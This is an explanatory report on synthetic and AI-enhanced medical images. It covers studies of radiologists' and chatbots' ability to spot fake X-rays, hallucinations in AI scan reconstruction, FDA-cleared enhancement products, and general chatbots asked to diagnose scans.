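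Seven of the 17 radiologists, or 41%, became suspicious without prompting, but some accounts misreport this figure as the share of synthetic images identified. *The Other Side of the Stethoscope* (Chingarande, 2026), an ethics paper, states that the radiologists identified only 41% of the synthetic images without prompting. A press release from AI or Not, a company that promotes software for detecting AI-made images, makes the same mistake. This part of the study could not show what share of the fakes people caught, because the researchers had not yet asked anyone to sort the images into real and fake. A radiologist who became suspicious of a few images counted as one of the seven.

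The researchers then told the radiologists the purpose of the study and asked them to label every image as real or synthetic. The radiologists averaged 75% accuracy on the GPT-4o set, with individual scores from 58% to 92%, and 70% on a separate set of 110 chest X-rays, half of them from RoentGen. Guessing would have scored about 50% on either set. The difference between the two averages could be due to chance. The paper's abstract gives 62% to 78% as the confidence interval, or margin of uncertainty, around the 70% average, while the press release gives it as the range of the radiologists' scores.

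The radiologists misjudged both fake and real X-rays. *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?* (Hall, 2026) quotes Tordjman as saying that one in five of the AI-generated X-rays went undetected. If that rate applies to the GPT-4o set, an overall accuracy of 75% means that the radiologists also called about 30% of the real X-rays fake.

Four AI models that accept images did the same sorting task. On the GPT-4o set, GPT-4o scored 85.1% and OpenAI's newer GPT-5 scored 82.5%. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 59.1% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 56.5%, little better than guessing. None of them caught every fake in either set. Hall also reports that GPT-4o's score fell to 75.5% on the RoentGen set, so it was better at spotting its own images than another model's.

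Many of the fakes looked too perfect. Hall reports that the radiologists most often named overly smooth bones with an outer layer of constant thickness (47% of cases), uniform grain across the image (35%) and slightly unnatural soft tissue (30%). Real X-rays have irregular grain because of the physics of the radiation. Fractures in the fakes were unusually clean and often affected only one side of the bone. Dennstädt's *Radiologists & AI often fail to detect manipulated X-ray images* adds that the models sometimes left out or misdrew the shadows of the nail beds in a hand and the fine blood vessels in the lungs.

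Years of experience made no difference to the scores. Specialists in bones and joints did better than other radiologists, perhaps because many of the GPT-4o images showed bones.

### Whether newer models are harder to catch

Image generators have improved since GPT-4o. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested two newer ones, OpenAI's gpt-image-2 and Google's gemini-3-pro-image-preview. They began with 320 real chest X-rays from one hospital, 80 each for an enlarged heart, air around a lung, fluid around a lung, and pneumonia. For each X-ray, they wrote a prompt giving the patient's age, sex and findings from the original radiology report.

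Each model made two fakes per prompt, one from the text alone and one from the text plus a normal X-ray of a different person of the same sex and similar age, with an instruction to add the disease. This produced 1,280 fakes. Four radiologists with four to 20 years of experience judged them one at a time, mixed with the 320 real X-rays. They knew the supposed patient's age, sex and diagnosis, but not how many images were fake.

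The radiologists caught 45.0% of the fakes and wrongly called 7.6% of the real X-rays fake. They caught 56.1% of the fakes made from text alone, but only 34.0% of those based on a real X-ray. Fakes from OpenAI's model were harder to catch, and the radiologists missed those based on a real X-ray about 70% of the time.

The fall from roughly 80% of fakes caught in Tordjman's study to 45% in Wang's makes the change look larger than it is, because Wang's radiologists were much less willing to call an image fake. A fairer comparison uses balanced accuracy, the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of real images recognized as real. Random guessing would score 50% on average. The table also includes an older experiment from *DeepFake knee osteoarthritis X-rays from generative adversarial neural networks deceive medical experts* (Prezja, Paloneva and colleagues, 2022).

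| Study | Synthetic images | Readers | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prezja and colleagues | Knee X-rays from a purpose-built model | 15 | 61% |
| Tordjman | Various X-rays from GPT-4o | 17 | 75% |
| Tordjman | Chest X-rays from RoentGen | 17 | 70% |
| Wang and colleagues | Chest X-rays from newer models, text only | 4 | 74% |
| Wang and colleagues | Chest X-rays from newer models, text and a real X-ray | 4 | 63% |

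By this measure, the newer models' text-only fakes were about as easy to catch as GPT-4o's. Detection got clearly harder only when the model had a real X-ray to work from, because it then had to draw only the disease and could copy the ribs, grain and contrast. The two 2026 studies can be compared only loosely because they used different radiologists and body parts, and 80% of Wang's images were fake, compared with half of Tordjman's. The comparison within Wang's study is firmer because the same four people judged both kinds of fake.

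Prezja and colleagues had produced convincing fake knee X-rays by 2022, but they had to train their own model on 5,556 real ones. Anyone with a chatbot can now make a fake by typing a sentence.

AI-generated X-rays may also be easier to identify than other synthetic scans. Robert Cronshaw and Michelle Williams of the University of Edinburgh showed 182 radiologists 20 synthetic scans of several types and 10 real ones, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images*. The radiologists were right about 91% of the X-rays but only 70% of the CT images, and just 24% recognized the most convincing fake, a head CT. With so few images of each type, the differences could be due to chance.

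### Why a realistic image is not evidence about a patient

A real X-ray depends on the patient's body. If the patient had a tumor in the lung, less radiation would get through there and the picture would be different.

An image generator given the prompt "chest X-ray of a 60-year-old man with pneumonia" produces one example of how such an X-ray usually looks. A second request would produce different ribs and a different patch of pneumonia, and neither picture would show a real patient's lungs.

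Doctors measure the strength of a test result with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that result in a patient with the disease divided by its probability in a patient without it. Multiplying the odds of disease before the test by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. The test in the earlier worked example flags 90% of sick people and 10% of healthy people, so a positive result has a ratio of 9. It raises the odds from 1:199 to 9:199, which corresponds to the 4.3% positive predictive value in that example.

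A picture made from a prompt has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. The patient's body has no effect on the picture, so the picture is equally likely whether the patient is sick or healthy, and it doesn't change the odds of disease. If a doctor who had examined the patient wrote the prompt, the picture might show the right disease, but the information would have come from the doctor.

In the fakes that Wang and colleagues based on a normal X-ray, the ribs and heart resemble those of an actual person, but the disease comes from the prompt. A model that alters a patient's own scan also produces an image that is only partly measured.

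### What synthetic X-rays are good for

Synthetic scans can help developers train diagnostic software when real scans are scarce or private. In November 2026, Peng, Lam and colleagues tried this with Nano Banana, a general-purpose image generator, in *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* They generated 300 chest X-rays, half showing pneumonia and half healthy, and used 220 of them to train a classifier, a program that sorts images into categories.

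They scored the classifier by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen sick patient's image above a randomly chosen healthy person's. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The classifier scored 0.994 on synthetic X-rays not used in its training.

The researchers then tested the classifier trained on synthetic X-rays on two public collections of real ones. It scored 0.877 on a collection of 14,863 and 0.792 on one of 5,856. The second includes children, while the synthetic X-rays all represented adults, which may explain part of the drop. A classifier they trained on the same number of real X-rays scored 0.908 and 0.845. The differences between the two classifiers were not statistically significant, but the study was too small to establish that synthetic training images are as good as real ones.

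A developer who had tested only on synthetic images would have reported a nearly perfect program. Even the tests on real X-rays are not enough evidence for a diagnostic claim. The researchers excluded people with other X-ray abnormalities from the larger collection, but hospitals see many such patients. They also counted every cloudy area in the lungs as pneumonia, though some have other causes. An AUROC measures how well a program ranks patients, not how many sick people it would miss at the cut-off a hospital used.

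Results for other kinds of scan were mixed. A classifier for detached retinas trained only on synthetic photographs of the eye scored 0.963 on a public collection but 0.663 on a private one. An existing model for eye images dropped almost as much, from 0.937 to 0.628, so synthetic training was probably not the main cause of the decline. Classifiers trained on synthetic images also tended to overestimate patients' risk, although those for pneumonia and kidney stones estimated it better than their counterparts trained on real images.

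How real the images looked was not a reliable guide to how useful they were. One clinician could tell the synthetic chest X-rays from real ones 76% of the time, yet the classifier had learned something about pneumonia from them. The researchers had also asked the generator for ultrasound images of the neck's main arteries in people of different body weights. Experts rated these images 4 out of 5 for plausibility on average. But when shown 50 pairs, they picked the heavier person's image correctly in 18, picked wrongly in 16 and could not choose in 16.

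Synthetic images can also supplement real ones. Peng and colleagues trained a program to estimate people's age group from real artery scans. Adding synthetic scans for ages with few real examples raised its average AUROC on real scans from 0.719 to as much as 0.747.

### How someone could mistake a synthetic scan for a real one

Researchers worry most about fraud. Tordjman gave the example of a lawsuit over a fabricated fracture, and also mentioned insurance claims and Munchausen syndrome, in which people feign or cause their own illness. Wang and colleagues point out that people could add a disease to a normal X-ray of their own chest and use it to claim disability benefits. Because the anatomy would be the claimant's own, comparing the image with older scans might not expose the fraud. It would work best where no insurer or court asks the hospital for the original file.

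Hackers could put fake scans into hospital records. Chingarande describes a hypothetical intruder who adds 47 synthetic images to a hospital's archive, one of which leads to a needless biopsy. In a 2019 experiment, Mirsky and colleagues found that radiologists misdiagnosed nearly all the CT scans in which software had added or removed signs of lung cancer.

Researchers might invent patients for a study, and Cronshaw and Williams urged journal editors to question discrepancies in images. Unlabeled fakes could also mislead honest researchers if they entered a public collection. Anyone who tested a diagnostic program on that collection would be using some synthetic images, and Peng's classifier looked far better on synthetic images than it was.

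Apps that turn an ultrasound scan into a lifelike picture of a baby's face can mislead people without anyone intending to. The scan may give the software a rough shape, but the model has to fill in the skin and fine features from what it has learned about other babies. If the scan is blurred around the mouth, the model will probably draw an ordinary lip even if the baby has a cleft. The picture may be a pleasant keepsake, but parents should not take it as reassurance about the baby's health.

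Few, if any, of these dangers have led to documented incidents involving a synthetic scan. Wang and colleagues did not study actual fraud, and Chingarande acknowledges that nobody knows how common such deception is. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, reviewed the research and concluded that the evidence on diagnostic risks came mainly from controlled tests, not from demonstrated harm to patients. A successful fake would not be recorded as a fake, so the lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried.

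Related kinds of deception are better documented. Baydili and colleagues list cases of social media videos that used real doctors' faces or voices to promote health advice. A fake X-ray would also be an obvious addition to a false insurance claim. Insurance Business' *AI is making fake claims easy. Australia's insurers are fighting back together* (2026) reports that insurers think their defenses have not kept up with doctored photos and invented paperwork. Recamara's *AI is making health insurance fraud faster, cheaper and harder to detect* (2026) reports that health insurers are strengthening their defenses against AI-made fraud.

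### Safeguards and their limits

Tordjman and colleagues want radiologists to practice spotting fakes and have published a set of images with quizzes. Training might help, though the radiologists' usual experience did not. But the visual clues are specific to particular models and could easily disappear. In a study by Peng and colleagues, an expert complained that the kidney stones in some synthetic CT images were too round or looked fake, so the researchers gave those comments to the generator as instructions. The average plausibility score of the ten images rose from 3.1 to 4.3 out of 5. A forger could use a published list of clues in the same way.

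Even radiologists who were good at spotting fakes would screen a hospital's X-rays poorly, because nearly all of the X-rays are real. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 X-rays were fake and radiologists performed as they did in Wang's study. They would catch 45 of the fakes and wrongly flag about 7,600 real X-rays, so fewer than 1 in 150 of the X-rays they flagged would be fake.

Fakes are easier to spot beside a real image. Wang and colleagues took the fakes that a radiologist had missed and showed the radiologist each one next to the real X-ray its prompt described. The radiologist picked out the fake about 80% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Doctors rarely have such a pair, but if they doubt a scan and the patient is available, they can take another one.

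Another proposal is for companies that run image generators to hide a watermark in every picture, which software can later detect. This works only if the company cooperates and the mark survives editing. Peng and colleagues removed Nano Banana's visible watermark when they cropped the bottom 30% off each chest X-ray, partly to make the images more useful for training. A hidden mark that covers the whole picture is harder to remove. But anyone can download an open-source model such as RoentGen and run it without adding a mark, so a scan without a watermark may still be fake.

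It may be more practical to prove that real scans are real. A scanner could calculate a short code from all the pixels of an image when it takes the image, then sign that code with a secret digital key. Software at the hospital, insurer or court could check the signed code with a matching public key. If anyone had changed even one pixel, the check would fail. Tordjman and colleagues suggest linking the signature to the technologist who took the scan. Wang and colleagues also propose logging each transfer and change.

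A signature shows only that the file has not changed since a particular device signed it. It would not reveal that the technologist had scanned the wrong person, and anyone who stole the key could sign fakes. Ordinary processing, such as cropping or reducing noise, also changes pixels, so each program that handles the image would have to record what it did and sign the new version. Scans already in hospital archives and those from older machines have no signature, so for years an unsigned scan would usually be genuine.

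Chingarande proposes that hospitals' viewing software mark images whose origin it cannot verify. Doctors would check further only for a particular reason, such as a rare finding in a low-risk patient, a scan that does not fit the symptoms, or a decision about a drastic treatment. Poorer hospitals would still be more exposed because they have less money for the equipment.

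## AI reconstruction and enhancement of real scans

Software can also rebuild or alter images from real scanners. Hospitals want scans that take less time or use less radiation or contrast agent (an injected substance that makes some tissues stand out), but these scans collect less information about the patient. AI can turn the poorer data into an image that looks like a full-quality scan. Unlike a chatbot-made X-ray, this image depends on the patient's body, but some of its content comes from what the model learned from other people's scans.

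### How a model fills in what the scanner missed

Researchers describe a scan with a short equation:

y = Ax + n

A scan can be modelled as y = Ax + n, where x is the true image (a list of brightness values for every point in the scanned part of the body), A is the measuring process, n is random noise, and y is the numbers the scanner records. Reconstruction software works backwards from y to estimate x. An MRI scanner collects data one line at a time, so a scan accelerated fourfold skips about three quarters of the lines.

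Suppose an image has only two pixels and the scanner records only their sum. A reading of 10 fits two pixels of 5, a 9 and a 1, or any other pair that adds up to 10. More generally, if a change z to the image has no effect on the measurements, so that Az = 0, then A(x + z) = Ax. The set of all such changes is called the null space of A. If a patient's brain differed from a healthy one only by a change in the null space, no software could detect the difference using the measurements y.

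Real lesions usually affect a scan's measurements at least slightly, but the effect may be smaller than the noise. Software cannot reliably show a detail that distinguishes two images if noise could explain the difference between their measurements. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) applies this limit to fast MRI scans.

The software therefore has to choose among many images that fit the data, and an AI model favors those that resemble its training set. Suppose a patient's data fit a healthy brain and a brain with a rare lesion equally well, and only 1 in 100 such patients in the training set had the lesion. A model that picks the most likely image will leave the lesion out every time. A model that averages the possible images will draw it at about 1% of its true strength. A diffusion model that picks an image at random, in proportion to its probability, will draw the lesion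 in about 1% of these patients, regardless of whether they have it. If the lesion were common in the training set, the same models would tend to add it to healthy people.

*Generative Priors for Total-Body PET Reconstruction* (2026) describes how a diffusion model can use a patient's measurements to reconstruct an image. Positron emission tomography (PET) detects radiation from an injected tracer that collects in active tissue, including many tumors. At each step, the model removes some noise from the image, and the program then adjusts the image to fit the recorded data better. The researchers tested this method on a random 10% of the events a scanner had recorded and compared the results with images made from all the events.

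Developers often check a reconstruction by calculating what the scanner would have recorded from it and comparing that with the actual measurements. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* (Mai, Pham and colleagues, 2026) points out that this check cannot detect errors in the null space, the part of the image that does not affect the measurements, whether the model has erased a lesion or invented a blood vessel. Skipping more measurements makes a scan faster but enlarges the null space, so the check can miss more errors. *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (2025) accepts that hallucinations may not be entirely avoidable and suggests giving doctors a map of the uncertain areas.

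### Early evidence that models add and remove features

In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) trained 33 models to convert one type of brain MRI image into another. They used three methods and varied the share of target images with tumors from 0% to 100%. They then converted 300 new images and used a separate program, which was about 80% accurate, to judge whether each result showed a tumor.

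One method, CycleGAN, learns from two unmatched collections of images and is trained to make its output look like the second collection. The model removed tumors when the second collection contained only healthy brains, and added them when it contained only brains with tumors. A simpler method that learned from matched pairs and minimized the error at each pixel was much less affected, though it failed on tumors if its training data contained none.

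Cohen and colleagues called their example, which used simulated MRI data and extreme training sets, a caricature. It still showed that a model can produce a convincing image that changes the diagnosis. They recommended that doctors not interpret translated images directly, but did not object to using such images to train other software.

Antun, Renna and colleagues tested six AI models that reconstruct MRI and CT images from incomplete measurements in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (2019, journal version 2020). They searched for tiny changes to an image that would alter its reconstruction the most. Changes almost invisible to the eye produced serious false features in several models' reconstructions, while older, non-AI methods remained stable.

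The researchers also added small card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT" to scans, as stand-ins for details such as a small tumor. One CT model lost all of them, perhaps because its training images contained only ellipses. An MRI model called Deep MRI preserved them well, although it was among the models most easily disrupted by tiny changes. Three of the models produced worse images when given more measurements than in training.

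In these tests, an algorithm chose the tiny changes to do as much damage as possible, and Antun and colleagues acknowledged that such errors might be rare in practice. The tests also predate the use of diffusion models for reconstruction.

In the 2020 fastMRI challenge, a competition to reconstruct brain scans from incomplete data, radiologists found false features even though no one was searching for a worst case. *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2020) describes 19 entries from eight groups. The organizers discarded three quarters or seven eighths of the measurements from complete scans. Six radiologists then compared the finalists' images with the complete scans.

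One model in the competition drew a false blood vessel, possibly because surgical staples had disturbed the signal. Another drew a bright line that looked like a fluid-filled cleft, and a third added a false groove or vessel. Some models made an abnormality look more normal, which could lead a doctor to miss it. Several radiologists said none of the images made from one eighth of the data would be acceptable. The competition did not measure how often these errors occurred, since the radiologists judged only six patients' scans in each of its three parts.

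### Why a high similarity score can hide a missing lesion

The false features in the fastMRI challenge appeared in images with high structural similarity (SSIM) scores. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows of two images, then averages the results into a score, which is 1 for identical images.

Another common score, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), is

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(M² / MSE)

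M is the highest possible brightness. MSE, the mean squared error, is the average squared difference in brightness between matching points in the two images. PSNR is measured in decibels, and a higher value means a closer match.

A small lesion has little effect on the average squared error of a whole scan, as an example based on a calculation by Mai and colleagues shows. Suppose an image divides a 1.4-liter brain into 1.4 million cubes of one cubic millimeter, and the squared error averages 1 throughout. A stroke 5.8 millimeters across fills about 100 of those cubes. If a model erases the stroke and the error in those cubes rises to 100, the average for the whole brain rises only to about 1.007.

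New MSE = (1,399,900 × 1 + 100 × 100) / 1,400,000 = 1.007

Fall in PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1.007) = 0.03 decibels

A score of 35.00 would fall to 34.97, even though the patient's stroke had disappeared from the image. SSIM is also an average over the whole image, so it too dilutes a small error. Squared error is the same whether a point is too bright or too dark, so hiding a bright lesion adds no more to it than an equally large but harmless error elsewhere.

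Similarity scores can still identify generally poor images. In 16 of the 18 cases that radiologists judged in the fastMRI challenge, the finalist with the highest structural similarity (SSIM) score also received the radiologists' best average ranking. But to find out whether a reconstruction preserves small strokes, researchers need scans of people with small strokes and must count how many of the strokes a reader or program finds.

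### Measuring hallucination directly

A reconstruction error, such as blurring, is not necessarily a hallucination. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) divides hallucinations into visible distortions and into plausible details that people can recognize as false only by comparing them with the true image.

Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, developed a program that searches for both. They work at the FDA, though the paper does not represent the agency's policy. The program divides an image into small patches and compares each with the same patch of a full-quality scan, separately for coarse and fine detail. If the patches stop matching at too coarse a level, the program flags a possible hallucination.

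They tested it on CT images whose resolution they had reduced fourfold and on MRI scans with two thirds of the data missing.

| Scan | Reconstruction method | PSNR (decibels) | SSIM | Patches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT, reduced resolution | Simple enlargement, no AI | 33.9 | 0.904 | 36.8% |
| CT, reduced resolution | AI model (SRGAN) | 36.7 | 0.945 | 3.7% |
| CT, reduced resolution | More advanced AI model (SR-WGAN) | 39.9 | 0.970 | 4.2% |
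| MRI, nearly all data | Standard calculation | 30.5 | 0.96 | 1.0% |
| MRI, one third of data | Standard calculation | 27.7 | 0.92 | 30.6% |
| MRI, one third of data | AI model (U-Net) | 28.2 | 0.93 | 21.9% |
| MRI, one third of data | Older non-AI method | 28.1 | 0.93 | 21.4% |

The more advanced CT model scored about 3 decibels higher than the other AI model. That difference is roughly a hundred times the drop in score from erasing the stroke in the earlier example. Yet the program flagged slightly more of the advanced model's patches. Both models did far better than simple enlargement. With one third of the MRI data, AI recovered only part of what the scan had lost and did no better than the older method.

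Some flags were false alarms, which may explain the difference between the two CT models. The samples were also small, consisting of four MRI images and one patient's CT images. The MRI model was trained on scans of adults but tested on scans of children. Still, some of the errors could matter to a doctor. One CT image showed two loops of bowel where the patient had one continuous loop. Another showed air in place of fat, and radiologists look for even small amounts of misplaced air.

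None of these models used diffusion. *Generative Translation Priors* (2026) compares a new diffusion method for low-dose PET with an existing one. Both use the patient's CT scan as a guide. At the lowest dose, the existing method scored 0.40 decibels higher in PSNR and 0.001 higher in SSIM. But in an example image, a small tumor was clear with the new method and much fainter with both the existing method and a conventional reconstruction. Such a small difference in scores and one example chosen by the new method's developers cannot show which method is better at preserving tumors.

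A diffusion model can also produce many different images from the same measurements. *Multi-Source Static CT with Adaptive Fluence Modulation to Minimize Hallucinations* (2025) uses the variation among them to estimate the model's uncertainty. Mai and colleagues object that a model can be wrong even when its estimated uncertainty is low. In the earlier example of a rare lesion, about 99 of every 100 images would show no lesion, even for a patient who had one.

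Other researchers have built tests with known answers. *HalluGen* (2025) describes a diffusion model that inserts false features into reconstructions of 1,450 brain MRI images, so that developers can check whether their detection programs find them. *Tackling Hallucination from Conditional Models for Medical Image Reconstruction with DynamicDPS* (2025) compares the volumes of brain structures, some of which matter in diagnosing Alzheimer's disease. This comparison could reveal a structure that the model had drawn too small, but would probably miss a tiny lesion.

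Radiologists who take part in these studies often rate how good the images look. In *Accelerating Stroke MRI with Diffusion Probabilistic Models through Large-Scale Pre-training* (2026), the average score for overall quality in one group of patients was 4.8 for accelerated scans and 4.5 for standard ones. In another group, accelerated scans averaged 4.0 and standard scans 4.4, a difference that could be due to chance. These ratings do not measure how many strokes the radiologists would have found. *Diffusion Probabilistic Generative Models for Accelerated, in-NICU Permanent Magnet Neonatal MRI* (2025) describes a study designed to check for invented or missing structures in newborns' brains. In its first part, two radiologists rated 36 sets of images without knowing which ones AI had reconstructed. Such ratings may not expose a false structure, because it can look just as clear as a real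 one.

Mai and colleagues reviewed 263 studies of brain MRI reconstruction and found only 18 that reported both a similarity score and a reader's assessment of the same data. Of the studies of generative methods, 39% mentioned hallucination or a related failure, but only 11% used human readers. These figures are minimums because the reviewers took them mainly from titles and abstracts. The review does not estimate how often reconstruction software erases lesions in hospitals. *DM4CT* (2026), a comparison of diffusion models for CT, calls for rigorous clinical validation before anyone uses the models on patients.

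### The case for faster scans and lower doses

Imaging without AI reconstruction also has drawbacks. Long MRI scans are uncomfortable, limit how many patients a hospital can see, and give patients more time to move, which blurs the image. Older processing methods can also create false findings. Mai and colleagues cite a standard MRI filter that produced spots resembling tiny brain bleeds.

Some of the best evidence for faster scanning comes from a study, also described by Mai and colleagues, that compared a two-minute, AI-assisted brain MRI protocol with a standard ten-minute one. Two radiologists read both versions of 66 examinations without knowing which was which, and the main diagnosis was the same in 65. They rated overall diagnostic quality about the same and saw less motion blur in the fast scans, but preferred the standard scans for noise and distortion.

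In the remaining case, a tiny spot that might have been a recent stroke was harder to see on the fast scan. The AI may not have been the cause, since the fast scan also used thicker slices (5 millimeters instead of 4) and the spot was smaller than a slice. One disagreement in 66 is encouraging for common diagnoses, but the study was too small to show how often the fast protocol would miss small strokes.

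The benefits also depend on how much data the scan leaves out. Muckley and colleagues note that earlier research had validated AI reconstruction for clinical use with a quarter of the usual data, but radiologists in their competition were reluctant to accept images made from an eighth. Mai and colleagues describe another study in which radiologists considered 65 of 69 sets of images good enough for possible screening at up to 14 times the normal speed, but required slower scans for full diagnostic quality.

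For CT and PET, the main attraction is a lower radiation dose. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that diffusion models have outperformed older reconstruction methods at detecting subtle bleeding on CT. This is more useful evidence than a higher similarity score because doctors need to see such bleeding. The review recommends testing generative models for the accuracy of individual pixels, the realism of larger features, and usefulness for a clinical task.

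### Three products the FDA has cleared

The FDA has cleared many products that enhance scans, and it publishes a summary of each company's application. It cleared SubtleHD, AiMIFY and BoneMRI through the 510(k) process. These three products work on finished images rather than the scanner's raw measurements, so they cannot check their output against those measurements, as reconstruction software can.

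**SubtleHD** reduces noise in MRI images. The FDA (2025) cleared it for images of any part of the body. Its stated use is "noise reduction and increasing image sharpness", which does not include detecting disease. Its maker, Subtle Medical, reported significant improvements in PSNR and SSIM and a successful reader study of image quality. The company compared SubtleHD with older products, including one from AIRS Medical, whose team won the fastMRI challenge.

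Subtle Medical says the software can cut MRI scan times by up to 80% for certain sequences (individual parts of an MRI examination), according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Newly FDA-Cleared AI Software Facilitates Advanced Denoising and Accelerated Scan Times*. The hospital takes a faster, noisier scan, and the software then reduces the noise. The software keeps the original image alongside the enhanced one so the doctor can still consult it, but the original is noisier than a standard scan.

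Image-quality tests can partly guard against lost detail. For SubtleMR, an older product, Subtle Medical had to show that the signal-to-noise ratio improved by at least 5%. According to Innolitics, which maintains a database of FDA clearances, the company also had to show that ratings of how visible small structures were differed by no more than half a point. This test could reveal general blurring, but it does not measure how many small lesions remain visible.

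**AiMIFY**, also from Subtle Medical, makes contrast agent stand out more in brain MRI. It compares images taken before and after an injection of gadolinium, a common contrast agent, and amplifies the difference between them. The FDA (2024) cleared it to increase three measures of how strongly tissue stands out when it takes up the agent. The clearance covers only scans with the standard dose, so it does not support giving patients less contrast agent.

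The company tested AiMIFY on 95 brain scans, 57 of which showed lesions. The main target was an average improvement of at least 50% in each measure. For the contrast-to-noise ratio (the difference in brightness between two areas divided by the noise), the company reported about 560% across all cases and 832% for those with lesions. A large improvement in this ratio shows that bright areas are easier to see, but not that doctors find more tumors or make fewer mistakes.

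AiMIFY also brightens ordinary blood vessels, which can make images harder to read. The FDA approved the company's plan for a future feature that would suppress these vessels. Before releasing it, the company must test it on lesions that look like blood vessels to make sure the software does not hide them. Hiding a lesion could harm a patient, and an average over all scans might miss this error.

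The makers' publicity for AiMIFY goes beyond its cleared use. Subtle Medical announced that the software was designed to improve brain MRI "particularly for detecting small and poorly enhanced lesions". It also said that AiMIFY could as much as double the contrast from a standard dose. This could help if it made faint tumors easier to find, but a claim about detecting lesions needs evidence about detection as well as contrast.

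**BoneMRI**, from the Dutch company MRIguidance, turns an MRI scan into an image that resembles a CT scan of the bones. This is image translation, the task that Cohen and colleagues studied. A patient who needs a view of the bones might therefore avoid the radiation of a CT scan. MRIguidance describes the product as an aid to diagnosis and treatment planning, according to AuntMinnie's *MRIguidance secures FDA clearance for BoneMRI*.

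The first version covered only the pelvis. The FDA cleared it in December 2021, according to the agency's *510(k) Premarket Notification* record. According to Innolitics, the company had required that the average error in its test on 61 patients be below 1 millimeter for the outline of the bones and below 55 Hounsfield units for bone density. On this CT scale, water is 0 and air is about −1,000.

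A later version added part of the lower spine. In its statement of the tool's use, the FDA rules out "diagnosis or monitoring of (primary or metastatic) tumors" and warns that the images "are not intended to replace CT images". These restrictions fit the limits of the tests, because a model could outline a pelvis to within a millimeter on average and still fill in a small hole that a tumor had made in the bone.

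The FDA cleared a third version in March 2024, according to the 510k Database. It covers more of the spine and is for patients aged 12 and over. Its makers tested it against CT scans in 193 cases, Innolitics reports. The warning now says that the images are not meant to replace CT "in general" but can show the shape and density of bones. The ban on using them for tumors remains.

BoneMRI produces a type of image that the scanner never took. SubtleSYNTH, also cleared by the FDA, synthesizes an additional type of MRI image. The FDA apparently does not count these products as generative, since the official count of authorized generative devices was still zero in September 2026. They nevertheless carry some of the same risk of adding or removing a finding.

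## General chatbots asked to read scans

On October 29, 2024, Elon Musk asked users of X to send their X-rays, PET scans and MRIs to Grok, a general-purpose chatbot made by his company xAI. He wrote that Grok was "already quite accurate" at analyzing medical images and would become "extremely good". By the next day the post had 39.3 million views, according to AuntMinnie's *Elon Musk invites submission of medical images to xAI's Grok*.

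The FDA has reviewed the stated use of image-enhancement products such as SubtleHD. A general chatbot accepts almost any picture and any question, and it may answer with a diagnosis although its maker has never had to show the FDA how often its diagnoses are right.

### What the makers promise

Users soon began posting their scans and asking Grok to diagnose them. According to Deccan Herald's *Elon Musk asked people to upload their health data. X users obliged*, the hope was that Grok would learn to interpret scans accurately if enough people supplied them. Musk had also asked people to report where Grok was right or needed work. But most patients do not know what their scans show. If Grok missed a tumor and the patient replied that the answer was helpful, the feedback would reward the mistake. Useful training data would need a reference standard, such as a biopsy result.

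Some early users said Grok's readings were accurate, but it mistook a broken collarbone for a dislocated shoulder, according to *Privacy concerns mount as Elon Musk's Grok takes on health data* (Becker's Hospital Review). Black Enterprise (2024) reported that Grok mistook a mammogram of a harmless breast cyst for an image of testicles. These anecdotes cannot establish an accuracy rate because people tend to post the most impressive and most ridiculous answers.

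Musk has since made stronger claims. *Elon Musk asked people to upload their medical data to X* (Fortune, 2026) quotes a video in which he said Grok "will give you a medical diagnosis" and that he had seen cases where it was better than what doctors said. He reposted the video in January 2026 with the words "Try it!" He also said he had "not seen it be wrong yet", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Urges Everyone to 'Try' Grok, Claiming it Can Match Doctors*. Laura Heacock, the breast radiologist who commented on Midjourney's scanner, wrote on X that non-generative AI methods still did better in medical imaging.

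Other companies have been more cautious in their written guidance. In 2025, OpenAI warned in its guide for developers that its models were not suitable for interpreting specialized medical images such as CT scans. Anthropic said in its guide that its chatbot, Claude, was not designed to interpret complex diagnostic scans. But few patients read guides for developers, and both companies' consumer chatbots gave a diagnosis when researchers uploaded a scan and asked for one.

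Patients who upload a scan also give up some privacy. HIPAA, the main US health-privacy law, binds hospitals, doctors and insurers, but generally not a social network where patients post their own records. Bradley Malin, a professor of biomedical informatics at Vanderbilt University, warned that "you don't exactly know what Grok is going to do with it".

### Chatbots and radiologists on hard cases

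In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) tested five chatbots on 50 difficult cases. Two radiologists chose the cases from submissions by colleagues at several institutions. The set included 24 CT images, 13 MRI images and 13 X-rays, each with one clear diagnosis that a reader could reach from the image alone. The researchers searched the web for copies of the images and found none, so the chatbots had probably not seen them in training.

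Four board-certified radiologists and four trainees took the same test. Everyone had to give one specific diagnosis for each image. An exact match earned one point and a partly correct answer half a point. The researchers ran each chatbot three times in August 2025 through its ordinary website, with its reasoning mode on.

Google released Gemini 3.0 Pro that November, and the team gave it the same 50 cases. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported a large improvement.

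| Reader | Score |
|---|---|
| Board-certified radiologists | 83% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, through Google's developer service | 57% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, through a web page | 51% |
| Radiology trainees | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% |
| OpenAI o3 | 23% |
| Grok-4 | 12% |
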